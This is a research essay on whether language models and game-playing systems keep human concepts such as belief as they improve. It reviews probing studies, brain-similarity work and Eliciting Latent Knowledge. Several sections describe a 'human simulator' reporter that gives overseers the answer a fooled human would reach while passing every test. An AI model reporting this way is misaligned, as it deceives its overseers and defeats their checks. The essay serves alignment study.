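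It is also unclear whether the shared abstractions form a distinct set. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a gear that has a speed of rotation and a temperature. One system might track the two separately, while another might track only a weighted sum of them. The weights can take any value, so there is a continuous range of possible concepts, and the hypothesis requires most systems to settle on a few of these. Similarly, a system predicting Mira might use a variable that blends where she thinks the keys are with where she usually looks. That variable could predict her well without matching any word we have. Chan, Lang and Jenner also criticised the earlier theory because its definitions depended on how one divides the world into variables, and because its supporters had run few experiments. The 2025 theorem assumes that both agents make the same division.

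### What the 2024 thread disagreed about

Wentworth thought Yudkowsky's view was probably wrong, but that the consequences would be severe if it were right. In that case, he expected that human concepts could still in principle be translated into the AI's internal language, but that the translations would be very long, so anyone trying to instil them would have to be very precise.

Yudkowsky replied in the thread that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected more divergence from human concepts in those that have to do with possible actions, and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example was "easy to understand", a category that a mind without anything like effort might lack. Such a mind might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. He regarded human values as heavily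 reflective. He also guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether today's methods can make an AI pursue a chosen goal at all.

The concept of belief depends partly on the person applying it, because people often judge what someone believes by asking what they themselves would think in her place. But where Mira thinks her keys are is a fact about Mira, and an AI could estimate it from what she has seen, said and done. A commenter similarly argued that one could learn to predict what an extraterrestrial species values without using any of the machinery one uses for self-reflection. Belief about keys therefore seems to depend less on who is judging than "easy to understand" does, which puts it closer to electrons on this scale. Intent probably depends more on who is judging, at least where it involves blame or what somebody would have wanted on reflection.

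Another reply drew the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky's argument that human values depend on what goes on inside people. Predictions about people depend on this too, and modelling people as pursuing goals is computationally efficient, so an AI that predicts them well should contain their values as fairly explicit variables. Somebody objected that what people pursue is often very different from what they say they value. The answer was that a good predictor would track both, because people describe themselves in terms of their stated values and act partly on that description. Similarly, knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps in predicting which mistakes students will make. The commenter thought researchers might find these variables in the AI, but did not expect the AI's own goals to resemble them. More than a year later, Wentworth allowed that "easy for a human to understand"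 might be a natural concept for predicting humans, but he still expected an AI to use it very differently than a person does.

The most direct argument that human concepts would be displaced came from a participant who expected powerful AIs to understand us perfectly well. In this view, our picture of the world contains some error, and greatly reducing that error requires a different picture. An adult can follow a four-year-old who explains politics as a struggle between Good people and Evil people, and can predict what the child will say next, while seeing that the picture has little to do with how governments work. The participant also thought that very powerful AIs would come to model the world like one another but not like us, so their abstractions would be natural in a sense without being ours.

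The analogy also shows a limit to the loss, because the adult keeps the child's concepts to predict the child. If people act on their ideas of belief and intent, those ideas are useful for predicting them, even if a better theory of the mind doesn't include them. Yudkowsky's reported remark about riding a bike concerned carbon atoms in diamond, and another commenter wondered whether he would be as confident about kindness to humans. The better theory of physics still includes carbon atoms, but commenters in the thread could not settle whether a better theory of people would still include beliefs.

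### What text requires

Dukakis's argument about a translation layer is more concrete for a language model, because people write constantly about what others think, want and mean to do, and the model has to predict those words. Dukakis also expected a preference for simple solutions to make the model's internal concepts themselves more like those of an English speaker. Someone else in the thread argued that a system with no access to human concepts could not read our books, so it would have to rediscover physics through its own slow experiments.

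If the right next word depends on where Mira thinks the keys are, a model that reliably predicts that word must carry that information in its activations. Words that depend on what someone believes appear in a large share of ordinary text, so training on shuffled data maintains whatever produces them.

But a model need not use this information for anything else. The story might continue with "She was sure they were in the..." or "She opened the...". One possible model uses a single belief variable to predict both. Another predicts what Mira does from a detailed record of her habits, her hurry and what she has seen, and works out a belief only when the next word describes her thoughts. If researchers changed the belief in each model from drawer to pocket, the first model would change both continuations, and the second would change only the one about what she was sure of. A third model might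 have no belief variable, only many separate rules for different phrases. All three could write equally good English.

A model that must represent beliefs to predict words about thoughts can use the same representation to predict actions with little extra capacity, which favours keeping it. Text also often states what someone believes and leaves out the underlying details. When a story says that Mira still thinks the keys are in the drawer, the model gets her belief directly, but it can't recover the state of her neurons from the page, however much capacity it has.

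Mira is a fictional character, so she has no neurons for a model to infer. She opens the drawer because an author decided that she has a false belief and wrote the scene to fit. Since the author used the concept of belief to write the text, a model that gets better at predicting the text has to get better at predicting how authors use that concept. A more accurate predictor might also use what the author knows about suspense, or how such stories usually end, but that information is still about what a writer does with Mira's false belief. Much the same is true of letters, court reports and arguments, because their writers also use the concept when they decide what to say.

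Wentworth suggested that a system predicting how an exam will be graded might do best by modeling the grader as a physical object, without modeling what the questions mean. But a system without enough compute to simulate the physics would have to predict the grader some other way, and the grader's belief about the right answer is an obvious thing to use.

None of this ensures that the translation stays faithful where people have written nothing. dxu raised this worry about a model that tracks transistors instead of opinions. Dukakis replied that training on a collection of separate documents does little to reward working out where the server is. He thought the danger was "accidental omniscience" more than alien abstractions, and that it would show up as worse performance on new data, which companies have good reason to fix. His view seems the better one for present language models, since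 predicting a philosopher's book from transistors would take far more computation than predicting it from opinions.

Text supports the concept of belief because writers describe what people think. A system that learned to predict people mainly from video would see Mira's movements without a writer's account of them. It would need a belief variable only if that variable helped predict what she does. If something else predicted her actions better with an acceptable amount of computation, the system would have no descriptions of her thoughts that still required the belief variable.

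## Do human-like concepts fade as models improve?

Theory alone doesn't settle whether a much better predictor would keep concepts such as belief and intent, but researchers can check whether the concepts in existing models become less human as the models improve. In 2019, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a prediction about this by Chris Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Hubinger warned that his post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, was his own interpretation of what Olah thought.

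Olah pictured a curve of how easy models are to interpret as they get stronger. The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy because each coefficient has a plain meaning. Somewhat stronger models are hard, and Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused versions. With more capacity, the concepts become clearer. For example, he had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue up to roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien".

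Hubinger suspected that the final drop in the curve appears only because a human is doing the interpreting. If people had help from other AI systems, interpretability might level off or keep rising. That help would make the new concepts easier to follow without making them more human-like.

The curve compares different models, whereas the claim from the 2024 thread is about what one network gains and loses during training. The curve also doesn't distinguish between gaining concepts that people lack and losing concepts that people have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* uses M for machine knowledge and H for human knowledge, so M ∩ H is the shared part and M − H is the part that only the machine has. Suppose that 80 of a model's 100 concepts are human ones, and that a stronger model keeps all 80 and adds 900 others. Only about 8% of the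 stronger model's concepts are human, so anyone who examined a few at random would find it alien, even though it has lost none of the human concepts.

One objection to the curve is that abstractions don't lie on a single line from worse to better, so a model can go from below human ability to above it without passing through human concepts. One way to check is to compare models' mistakes with children's. If a weak model's concepts were simply poorer than an adult's, it should make the same mistakes as a small child. If it makes mistakes that no child would make and avoids others that children often make, its concepts differ in kind as well as quality. A system might also have some concepts that are cruder than ours, some that match ours and some that are better, and a single curve for the whole system would hide those differences.

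The evidence has to be judged separately for each concept. When a model seems to become less human-like, it may have lost the concept, or its behaviour may just match human behaviour less closely. It also matters whether the model still uses the concept, and whether its training data contains human language, which is full of human concepts.

### AlphaZero and human chess concepts

AlphaZero, a system built by DeepMind, plays chess far better than any person. It learned entirely by playing against itself, so any human concepts it has can't have come from human language or human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result for the game. A search procedure uses these numbers to look ahead, and training then shifts the network's move probabilities towards the search's results.

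McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, followed human concepts through a training run of a million steps. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose authors had written formulas for things like king safety and threats. They also wrote 116 of their own, such as whether a player has a pawn pinned to the king. For each concept, they trained linear probes on the network's activations at every depth, from the first block of layers to the twentieth, and at many checkpoints. Each probe learned from up to 100,000 positions taken from human games. For concepts that take a range of values, its score on new positions was

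r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where *c* is the concept's value in a position, ĉ is the probe's estimate and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

Many concepts became readable at around step 32,000. In a longer preprint with the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that the r² for Stockfish's overall score was above 0.75 at depth 10 from step 64,000 onwards. It levelled off at about step 128,000 and did not fall afterwards. The team also fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the numbers of pieces on each side. By step 128,000, the formula's weights for the pieces were close to the values beginners learn from books.

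Three concepts did show some decline:

- Stockfish's score for threats became more readable as AlphaZero improved, and then less readable.
- After about 100,000 steps, its score for material (the pieces each side has) became less readable from the later layers.
- Its score for imbalance, a correction for the combination of pieces on each side, briefly helped to predict AlphaZero's evaluation at around step 32,000. Its weight was small even then and soon returned to about zero.

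None of these concepts vanished from the network. According to McGrath and colleagues, all three were most readable at an early depth in the well-trained network and much less readable further on. They suggest that later layers either use the information and discard it, or encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probes could still easily detect whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Accuracy for checkmate threats rose all the way through the network.

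AlphaZero still represents important individual threats, but Stockfish's way of combining threats into one number fits it less well. Different weights alone can't explain the poorer fit, because if a layer held every threat as a separate signal, a linear probe could add them up with Stockfish's weights. But the layer may keep only AlphaZero's own total. If that total has a correlation of 0.8 with Stockfish's, a probe that reads it can reach an r² of only 0.64. The study also penalized probes for using many activations, so they could miss a concept that the network spreads widely.

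The decline for threats is probably the closest chess example of what dxu described, since a human approximation fits less well late in training while the system gets stronger. But this approximation is a formula that programmers wrote for a machine. A chess player's idea of a threat is something like the attack on the queen, which the probes could still find.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, compared games between four checkpoints before he saw any of these measurements. He thought the network had only a crude grasp of material at step 16,000 and a solid one at step 32,000. By step 64,000 it understood king safety better. At step 128,000 it could judge which attacks would fail, so it sometimes accepted a sacrificed piece, defended, and won. Kramnik was describing familiar concepts that became more refined. However, his comparison covers only the first eighth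 of the run, and if human concepts do fade, one would expect it to happen later.

AlphaZero's training runs are also relevant to the objection that there isn't a single line of progress. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times, two runs strongly preferred one reply to the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, and the other two strongly preferred another that experts consider equally good. In the earliest recorded human games, nearly all players began with the same first move, and players later widened their choice, from 0.33 bits of uncertainty to 1.87. AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves equally likely (4.32 bits) and narrowed its choice to about 2.86. Yet a second run acquired the human concepts at very similar points in training and depths in the network to the first. Strong players seem able to differ a good deal in their preferences while sharing the concepts that describe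 a position.

Some evidence suggests that AlphaZero also has concepts that humans don't. McGrath and colleagues broke its activity into recurring patterns without using any human concepts, and could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games. They extracted new concepts from the network and had four leading grandmasters study example positions to test whether people could understand and apply them. These results fit the last part of Olah's curve if that part describes new concepts appearing, but they don't show that AlphaZero lost the old ones.

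### Why later layers are not later training

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report what looks like a much bigger loss. They studied an 18-layer transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. Its input is a string of characters that lists the pieces and their squares. The team took 1,500 positions that experts had chosen to illustrate strategic ideas and trained probes for six of these ideas, including the knight outpost, a square from which the opponent can't easily drive a knight away. The best kind of probe was right up to 85% of the time in the early layers, but accuracy had usually dropped to between 50% and 65% by layer 15.

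This finding comes from a single finished model, so it doesn't show a model becoming less human-like as it becomes more capable, which is how they describe it. Layer 15 is not a stronger player than layer 2, because the model runs through all its layers in order every time it chooses a move, and the later layers work on what the earlier ones have produced. A concept can be essential at layer 2 and no longer needed at layer 15. For example, a language model completing the story of Mira's keys might work out where she thinks they are in its middle layers, while its last layer needs only the word "drawer".

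To find a loss over training, researchers would have to probe the same layers at two or more checkpoints. The following figures are invented:

| | Layer 2 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway through training | 85% | 55% |
| End of training, if the model still computes the concept | 85% | 55% |
| End of training, if the model has lost the concept | 55% | 55% |

The results from Lomasov and colleagues resemble the second row. The AlphaZero study measured both depth and training time, and its probes also found some concepts that were much less readable in later layers than in early ones. This drop with depth appeared during training, as the network improved, but the early layers still carried the concepts.

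A second experiment used Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on the back row start in random places, so memorised openings help little. The transformer plays this variant at close to amateur level. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. When Lomasov and colleagues trained their best probe on ordinary chess and tested it on these positions, its accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. They conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns and has no real grasp of the concept. They may be right, but the probe had also been trained only on ordinary chess, which could explain some of the drop. A probe trained and tested only on Chess960 also scored 72%, but it had far fewer examples to learn from.

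The high scores in the early layers are also hard to interpret. Layer 2 is close to the raw list of pieces, so a probe may be able to work out part of the answer from where the pieces stand. None of these tests changes a concept inside the transformer to see whether the moves depend on it.

### Reading times

In language, the equivalent of chess players' concepts is readers' expectations about which word comes next. People take longer to read a word they didn't expect, so a model with human-like expectations should be able to predict how long people spend on each word.

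Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best...*, tested this with eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. They used two sets of human data, one from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace and one from an eye tracker that recorded 10 people reading 67 newspaper editorials. The researchers first predicted reading times from simple facts such as a word's length and its place in the sentence, then added the model's surprisal for the word (−log₂ *p*) and measured how much the prediction improved.

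For most of the models, surprisal gave the best fit at step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of training, and the fit then worsened until the end of the run, at about 300 billion tokens. Model size made no systematic difference at the peak, but by the end each increase in size worsened the fit. The fit depended mainly on how well a model predicted text, since the results for different sizes and checkpoints fell along one continuous curve. In a second experiment with even smaller models, the smallest ones reached their best fit at about step 2,000 and stayed there, apparently because they never predicted text well enough for their predictions to diverge from human expectations.

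This rise and fall fits Olah's curve, though it comes long before human-level performance on most tasks. The neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000, so the true peak could lie anywhere between about 1 and 4 billion tokens. Oh and Schuler also accept that the peak might shift if the first stage of the analysis accounted for word frequency. Still, the peak occurs at the same early stage as the reorganisation of features in the Pythia models.

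The decline after the peak seems to happen because the models become too good at prediction. Suppose a story about a ship's navigator is about to mention a sextant. After 2 billion tokens, a model might give the word a probability of 1 in 1,024, for a surprisal of 10 bits. After 300 billion tokens, it might give it 1 in 8, or 3 bits. If each bit of surprisal adds 4 milliseconds to the reading time, the predicted delay drops from 40 milliseconds to 12. People don't get better at guessing the word, so the later model underestimates how long they take to read it. Oh and Schuler think most of the words affected are nouns and adjectives.

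A poorer fit of this kind isn't evidence that the model has lost a concept. The better model may have all the knowledge behind the earlier guess, along with more facts about ships. It could even represent what an ordinary reader would expect, because writers often explain unfamiliar words and a model has to predict when they will. This experiment can't detect that, because surprisal reflects only the model's own expectations. It does show that a model trained entirely on human language can become less like people in how it behaves while it gets better at predicting what they write.

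### Similarity to the brain's language network

Brain recordings let researchers compare a model's internal activity with people's, not just its outputs. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did this for the language network, a set of regions mostly in the left half of the brain that respond to language. They used five sets of recordings from people reading or listening, and gave the same text to eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at 34 checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the brain's activity from the model's, and tested it on passages about other topics. They then divided the result by how well other people's brains predict the same person's activity, which is about the best a model can be expected to do.

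Similarity to the brain hardly changed during the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, and stayed roughly level for the rest of training. Up to about 2 billion tokens, the models that predicted text better were also closer to human brains and reading times. After that, this link weakened, and in the larger models, similarity to the brain and fit to reading times became negatively correlated. The models also became worse at matching reading times as they improved, but this does not independently confirm Oh and Schuler's result, because the reading times come from the same collection of stories.

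The word "outgrow" in the paper's subtitle describes the result better than "loss" would. If a model keeps its human-like features and adds others, a formula fitted to brain activity can pick out the old features and ignore the rest, so the measured similarity to brain activity stays level. The model's outputs depend on all its features, so they can still move away from human behaviour. This would explain both results, though nobody has shown that it happens inside these models. The brain measure is also fairly crude. Untrained networks score about half as high as trained ones, so a good part of the similarity doesn't depend on what a model has learned.

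The similarity followed grammatical ability much more closely than it followed knowledge and reasoning. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations emerges with their formal linguistic competence* (2026) finds a related pattern. As OLMo 2 and two Pythia models trained, a difference appeared between how well they predicted activity in the left and right halves of the brain. This difference grew in step with their scores on grammar tests but not with their arithmetic. OLMo 2 trained mainly on English, and both its grammar and the left-right difference developed later in French and Chinese than in English.

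Models seem to use whatever makes them resemble the brain. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes removing this resemblance from language models while trying to preserve their ability to model text. The altered models did worse on linguistic tests than control models that had kept the resemblance, while a version trained to resemble the brain more closely did better. Removing the resemblance could have damaged something else, although the control models were meant to rule out the more obvious possibilities.

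These results reveal little about belief, because the brain handles it outside the language network. AlKhamissi and colleagues mention that people with damage confined to the language areas can lose their language and still understand what others think. They suggest comparing models with the brain regions that support this understanding. In their results, the models' average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, including the Social IQa questions about people's motives and reactions, kept rising after the similarity to the language network had levelled off. This average is indirect evidence and could hide a decline on Social IQa, but it gives no sign that the models were losing their understanding of people.

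### Belief inside language models

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of belief in language models. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement to the story, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and recorded the model's activity as it processed the end of the text. They trained one set of probes on this activity to predict whether the statement was true in the story, and another to predict whether Noor would think it true.

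The second task is harder than it looks because working out what Noor would think requires knowing both which milk the statement names and whether she saw the swap. A linear probe couldn't combine these two facts correctly if it received them as separate signals, so if the probe succeeds, the model has probably combined them already.

In Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, many attention heads revealed whether the statement was true. Most of them revealed nothing about what Noor would think, but probes on a group in the middle layers got this right more than 80% of the time. The model's own answers were much worse, so in the terms used for Mira's keys, Mistral encoded the belief without expressing it. When asked to choose between two options for what the character believes, it was right in only 33% of the stories where the character was mistaken, while guessing would have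 scored 50%.

To test whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues pushed the activity of the most informative heads in the direction that represents "true for the character, false in reality". The table gives the results, in per cent, for Mistral and a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. The last two columns cover pairs of stories that differ only in whether the character sees the change, and the final column is calculated from the published scores.

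| Model | Right when the character knows | Right when the character is mistaken | Both versions right | Exactly one version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 95 | 33 | 31 | 66 |
| Mistral, random push | 97 | 33 | 32 | 66 |
| Mistral, belief push | 85 | 66 | 58 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 73 | 47 | 37 | 46 |
| DeepSeek, random push | 72 | 49 | 40 | 41 |
| DeepSeek, belief push | 63 | 74 | 38 | 61 |

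A model that ignores what the character saw will give the same answer to both versions and get exactly one right. After the push, Mistral got exactly one right much less often and both right almost twice as often, so its answers depended more on what the character knew. DeepSeek also did better when the character was mistaken, but it got exactly one version right more often. The push seems mostly to have made it more likely to give the answer that contradicts reality. These results are good evidence that Mistral uses a concept of belief, but weak evidence that DeepSeek does.

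Another test with Mistral suggests that the model predicts thoughts and actions at least partly from the same variable. Zhu and colleagues took the direction they had found with questions about belief and applied it while the model answered questions about what the character would do next. Accuracy for mistaken characters rose from 30% to 40%, and the share of pairs with both versions right rose from 26% to 33%. If Mistral predicted actions entirely from other information and used belief only to predict words about thoughts, applying the direction should have had no effect. The improvement is modest, so the model may well rely on other cues too. The researchers also found that the words in the story that most affected these directions described what the character wanted and first did, the event that changed things, and whether the character noticed it.

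Comparing models gives a rough idea of what happens as ability increases. On the belief questions, GPT-3.5 got both versions right in 53% of pairs and GPT-4 in 97%. On the questions about actions, the figures were 17% and 79%. Over this range, the stronger model's answers fitted people's beliefs better, the opposite of what fading would produce. But both models are old, and the comparison covers only their answers. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that critics regard such abilities as superficial and fragile, and think models may be reproducing patterns from their training text.

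These experiments tested only finished models, so they can't show whether the belief variable was stronger or weaker earlier in training. Zhu and colleagues list how it develops during training as a topic for future work. Mistral's low score on mistaken characters could mean that the model had not yet fully learned to use the variable, or that later training had weakened the variable's connection to the answers, and testing a single checkpoint can't distinguish these explanations.

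All the models in these belief experiments also learned from human writing. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar findings for LLaVA-Next-Video, a language model extended to process video. Linear probes on many of its attention heads can decode what a character in a scene believes. But the model may have learned the concept of belief from text. A closer equivalent of AlphaZero would be a model that learned from video alone to predict what people do.

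## Would tests reveal the loss?

None of the studies described so far found a language model losing the concept of belief, but this is reassuring only if the usual tests would have detected the loss. In the 2024 thread, Dukakis expected such a loss to happen very late, if at all, and thought the resulting failures would be hard to miss. dxu expected the model to stay accurate wherever anyone can check it and to go wrong only in cases where no human ever made the judgement it should follow.

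### What held-out data can check

Dukakis was relying on the ordinary practice of keeping some data out of training. Developers use one part of this data, the development set, to adjust the model's settings until it handles unfamiliar examples well, and save another part, the test set, for a final check. He argued that if a model predicted a philosopher's book from the transistors in a computer that stored it, the model would do worse on text written after training, and the company would notice.

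dxu answered that the held-out data usually comes from the same source as the training data. If every passage in the collection was sitting in some computer's memory when the developers gathered it, that is as true of the test passages as of the rest. Suppose *O* is a model that tracks the philosopher's opinions and *T* is one that tracks the transistors. The odds that training has produced *O* and not *T*, after someone sees how well the model predicts *n* words, are

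odds after = odds before × [p_O(word 1)/p_T(word 1)] × … × [p_O(word n)/p_T(word n)].

If both models give every word the same probability, each factor is 1, and another million test words do not change the odds. The starting odds depend on which target is easier to reach in training. dxu accepted this, and conceded that a more plausible model than the quantum-field one might well learn the philosopher's actual beliefs.

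| What the model has to predict | Recorded answer? | Model that tracks opinions | Model that tracks the old computer's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chapter held out of training | Yes | Right | Right |
| A book he writes later, on another machine | Yes | Mostly right | Wrong |
| What he would have thought of a problem he never met | No | Extends his opinions | Follows whatever the memory now holds |

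The case of the later book supports Dukakis, because developers can train a model on text up to some date and test it on text from after that date. dxu was concerned with the unmet problem, where the data "never actually comes into existence". dxu added that researchers can't set up this case, because recording the philosopher's answer to check the model creates something physical that the model could have been predicting all along.

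Random audits would avoid part of this difficulty. Suppose the model answers 10,000 questions, and an auditor then picks 100 of them at random to put to the philosopher. The model can't treat the audited questions differently, so its other answers should be about as good. If 3% of its answers were wrong, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Audits would also help with a problem dxu raised, that nobody can watch every output of a widely used chatbot. But they work only for questions that somebody could answer if asked, which excludes a dead philosopher's views and plans too complicated for any overseer to follow.

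Some of those questions may not have a single right answer. One commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* compared people to a thermostat. We can describe a thermostat's goal as keeping the whole room at 20 degrees or keeping only its own sensor at 20 degrees, and its normal operation fits both descriptions equally well. The two descriptions predict different behaviour when somebody holds a match to the sensor.

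Dukakis seems right about failures that later show up in practice, which include most failures in the products companies sell. But I doubt the remaining failures would be obvious. A model trained on the philosopher's books would probably still write in his style, and a fluent wrong answer looks much like a right one when there is nothing to compare it with.

### Translating or imitating

The same difficulty arises when people question a model about what it has worked out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible action. A reporter, trained as an extra output of the same network, uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. If a thief is going to put a fake picture of the diamond in front of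 the lens, the predictor must account for the trick to forecast the video accurately, but people watching the video will see only a diamond.

People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and two different kinds of reporter do equally well on those. One, a *direct translator*, converts the predictor's internal state into human terms, while the other, a *human simulator*, gives the answer a person watching the video would reach. Their answers differ only when people are fooled. If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

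In a hypothetical video, Mira glimpses Tom with her keys in the hall mirror as she leaves the house. The glimpse is too brief for a viewer to notice, but the predictor detects it. If asked where Mira thinks the keys are, a direct translator would answer "pocket" and a human simulator would answer "drawer".

Displacement would make the direct translator harder to learn. While the predictor has a belief variable, the translator only has to read it. If a better predictor no longer has one, the translator has to reconstruct Mira's belief from whatever replaced it, and that reconstruction could be long and complicated. The human simulator needs only a model of the viewer, which stays the same size. Losing the concept could therefore make training more likely to produce the human simulator, without lowering any test score.

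Christiano and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the best model "may simply throw away" all the familiar concepts. They don't think a mismatch as deep as the one between everyday objects and vibrating strings is very likely, and worry more about messy differences that no one could describe neatly. In one of their examples, which is close to the present question, an AI might make long-range forecasts from principles about memes and society that never refer to any individual's beliefs.

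A superseded concept can still be used correctly or incorrectly. Christiano and colleagues discuss people who explain influenza by miasma, or bad air, asking questions of an AI that explains it by viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party in the usual way, the AI should agree that there was miasma, because something real causes the pattern the word describes. It should not agree if someone poisoned the guests. Christiano and colleagues consider miasma too vague for a fair test of a reporter. A person's belief about where the keys are is much better defined, so a reporter that misreported it would be plainly wrong, even if the predictor had no variable for that belief.

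### A new reporter for each stage

One proposal is to keep the translation up to date as the model grows. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes it among 197 contest entries. Developers would train a series of predictors, each slightly more powerful than the last, with a reporter for each. Direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions about a simple predictor, so the first reporter may be honest. Training would favour small changes from each reporter to the next. If updating an honest reporter is always a smaller change than turning it into a human simulator, the later reporters should stay honest.

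The Center's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, fundamentally different method of prediction. In the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by fixed rules, a predictor can predict each square or follow the moving patterns called gliders. A new method may start with a tiny weight in the predictions, so the predictor changes smoothly, but the translator suddenly needs a whole new part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training applies a penalty of 5 to a routine update of the translator, 200 to a human simulator, and 1,000 to a translator for the new method. Training will keep the translator for the old method and add a human simulator for the new one.

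The predictor might link its two methods internally, which would give the reporter a link it could use to translate. The Alignment Research Center replies that improving the new method may reduce the predictor's errors more than building this link would, until the new method "eventually subsumes the old mode". As the new method displaced the old one, the reporter would drift from translating to imitating.

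How serious this is depends on how suddenly new methods appear and which concepts they replace. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* also raises the concern that new concepts could abruptly break a working translator. It describes this as likely for theoretical physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own concepts, but unlikely for everyday kinds such as dogs, tables and people. The best way to predict what people will call a dog may always be to use the features they use. The essay doesn't put the concept of belief in either group. As with "dog", the best way to predict how people will use words about belief may always be to use the features they use, but other features may better predict what people do.

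### Tests inside the network

Researchers who have saved checkpoints can look for the loss directly by using old and refitted probes, editing the concept, and comparing the model with an earlier reference checkpoint. The expected results below assume that the concept passed every test at the reference checkpoint.

| Condition at the later checkpoint | Old probe | Refitted probe | Editing the concept | Comparison with the reference |
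|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten | Fails | Fails | No effect | The reference answers better |
| Displaced | Fails | Fails | No effect | Equally good or better on familiar stories, perhaps worse on strange ones |
| Encoded but not expressed | Works, unless the feature has rotated | Works | Depends on where the link broke | The reference answers better, and brief retraining may close the gap |
| Encoded but not used | Works, unless the feature has rotated | Works | No effect | Similar answers, but edits change only the reference's |

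A refitted probe has the reporter's problem on a small scale, because people supply its labels. A language model may represent what a reader would conclude about Mira separately from whatever it uses to predict her. The probe could pick up the reader's conclusion, and it would then seem that nothing had changed. Models often contain information that their outputs don't yet reliably express, as with subject number in Pythia. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews other evidence of this.

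Editing is therefore the more informative test, but it can also mislead. The Alignment Research Center considered using a reporter to define changes to a predictor's state, and found that the smallest successful change might only signal which answer the tester wants. Similarly, a direction that researchers think represents Mira's belief may only make the word "pocket" more likely. A real belief edit should change where she looks, what she tells Tom and whether she is surprised, but not the model's answer about where the keys are.

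Even when nobody has labelled the stories, researchers can look for questions on which the reference checkpoint and the later model disagree. The later model will be right in most of these cases. If the reference is right on 800 of 1,000 two-way questions and the later model on 950, they disagree on between 150 and 250, and the later model is wrong on at most 50 of those. People can sort the disagreements by hand when the answers can be checked. On the philosopher's unmet problem, a disagreement shows only that at least one model has reached an unexpected conclusion.

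### A proposed experiment

The closest study to the proposal that follows, *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), measured how well Pythia and OLMo 2 models answer false-belief questions during pretraining. Averaged over pretraining, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia answered 34% correctly and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia 49%. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 also averaged 49%, but it scored 68% with one kind of cue to what the character knows and 30% with the other. These averages can't show whether accuracy rose and then fell, but they do suggest that models of this kind don't easily learn the concept of belief early in training.

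OLMo 2 13B is the best candidate of these, since it trained on 5 trillion tokens in its main stage and has intermediate checkpoints. Researchers would choose about 30 checkpoints, closely spaced at the start of training, and write 2,000 new pairs of stories like Mira's. The two versions of each pair would have the same number of tokens and differ only in whether she sees Tom move the keys. Each version would have endings about her actions ("She opened the...") and her thoughts ("She was sure they were in the...").

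Earlier work suggests some precautions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' representations of other people's beliefs shift when the wording changes in ways that shouldn't matter, so each story needs several paraphrases. According to *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), even a 70-million-weight Pythia accurately represents what an all-knowing reader would believe, so a probe for Mira's belief has to be tested on stories where she is mistaken. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* found that belief could be read from the middle layers onwards but not from the first ones, so the researchers should test every layer.

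At each checkpoint they would take three measurements. To see what the model expresses, they would compute

d = ln p("drawer") − ln p("pocket").

To see what it encodes, they would fit a new probe and subtract the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the untrained network. To see what it uses, they would take the belief direction **v**, scaled to length 1, and replace only that part of the activations *h* with its value from the version in which Mira sees the move:

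h_edited = h + (**v**·h_seen − **v**·h) **v**.

The share of the difference between the two versions that passes through the belief variable is then

U = (d_unseen − d_edited) / (d_unseen − d_seen).

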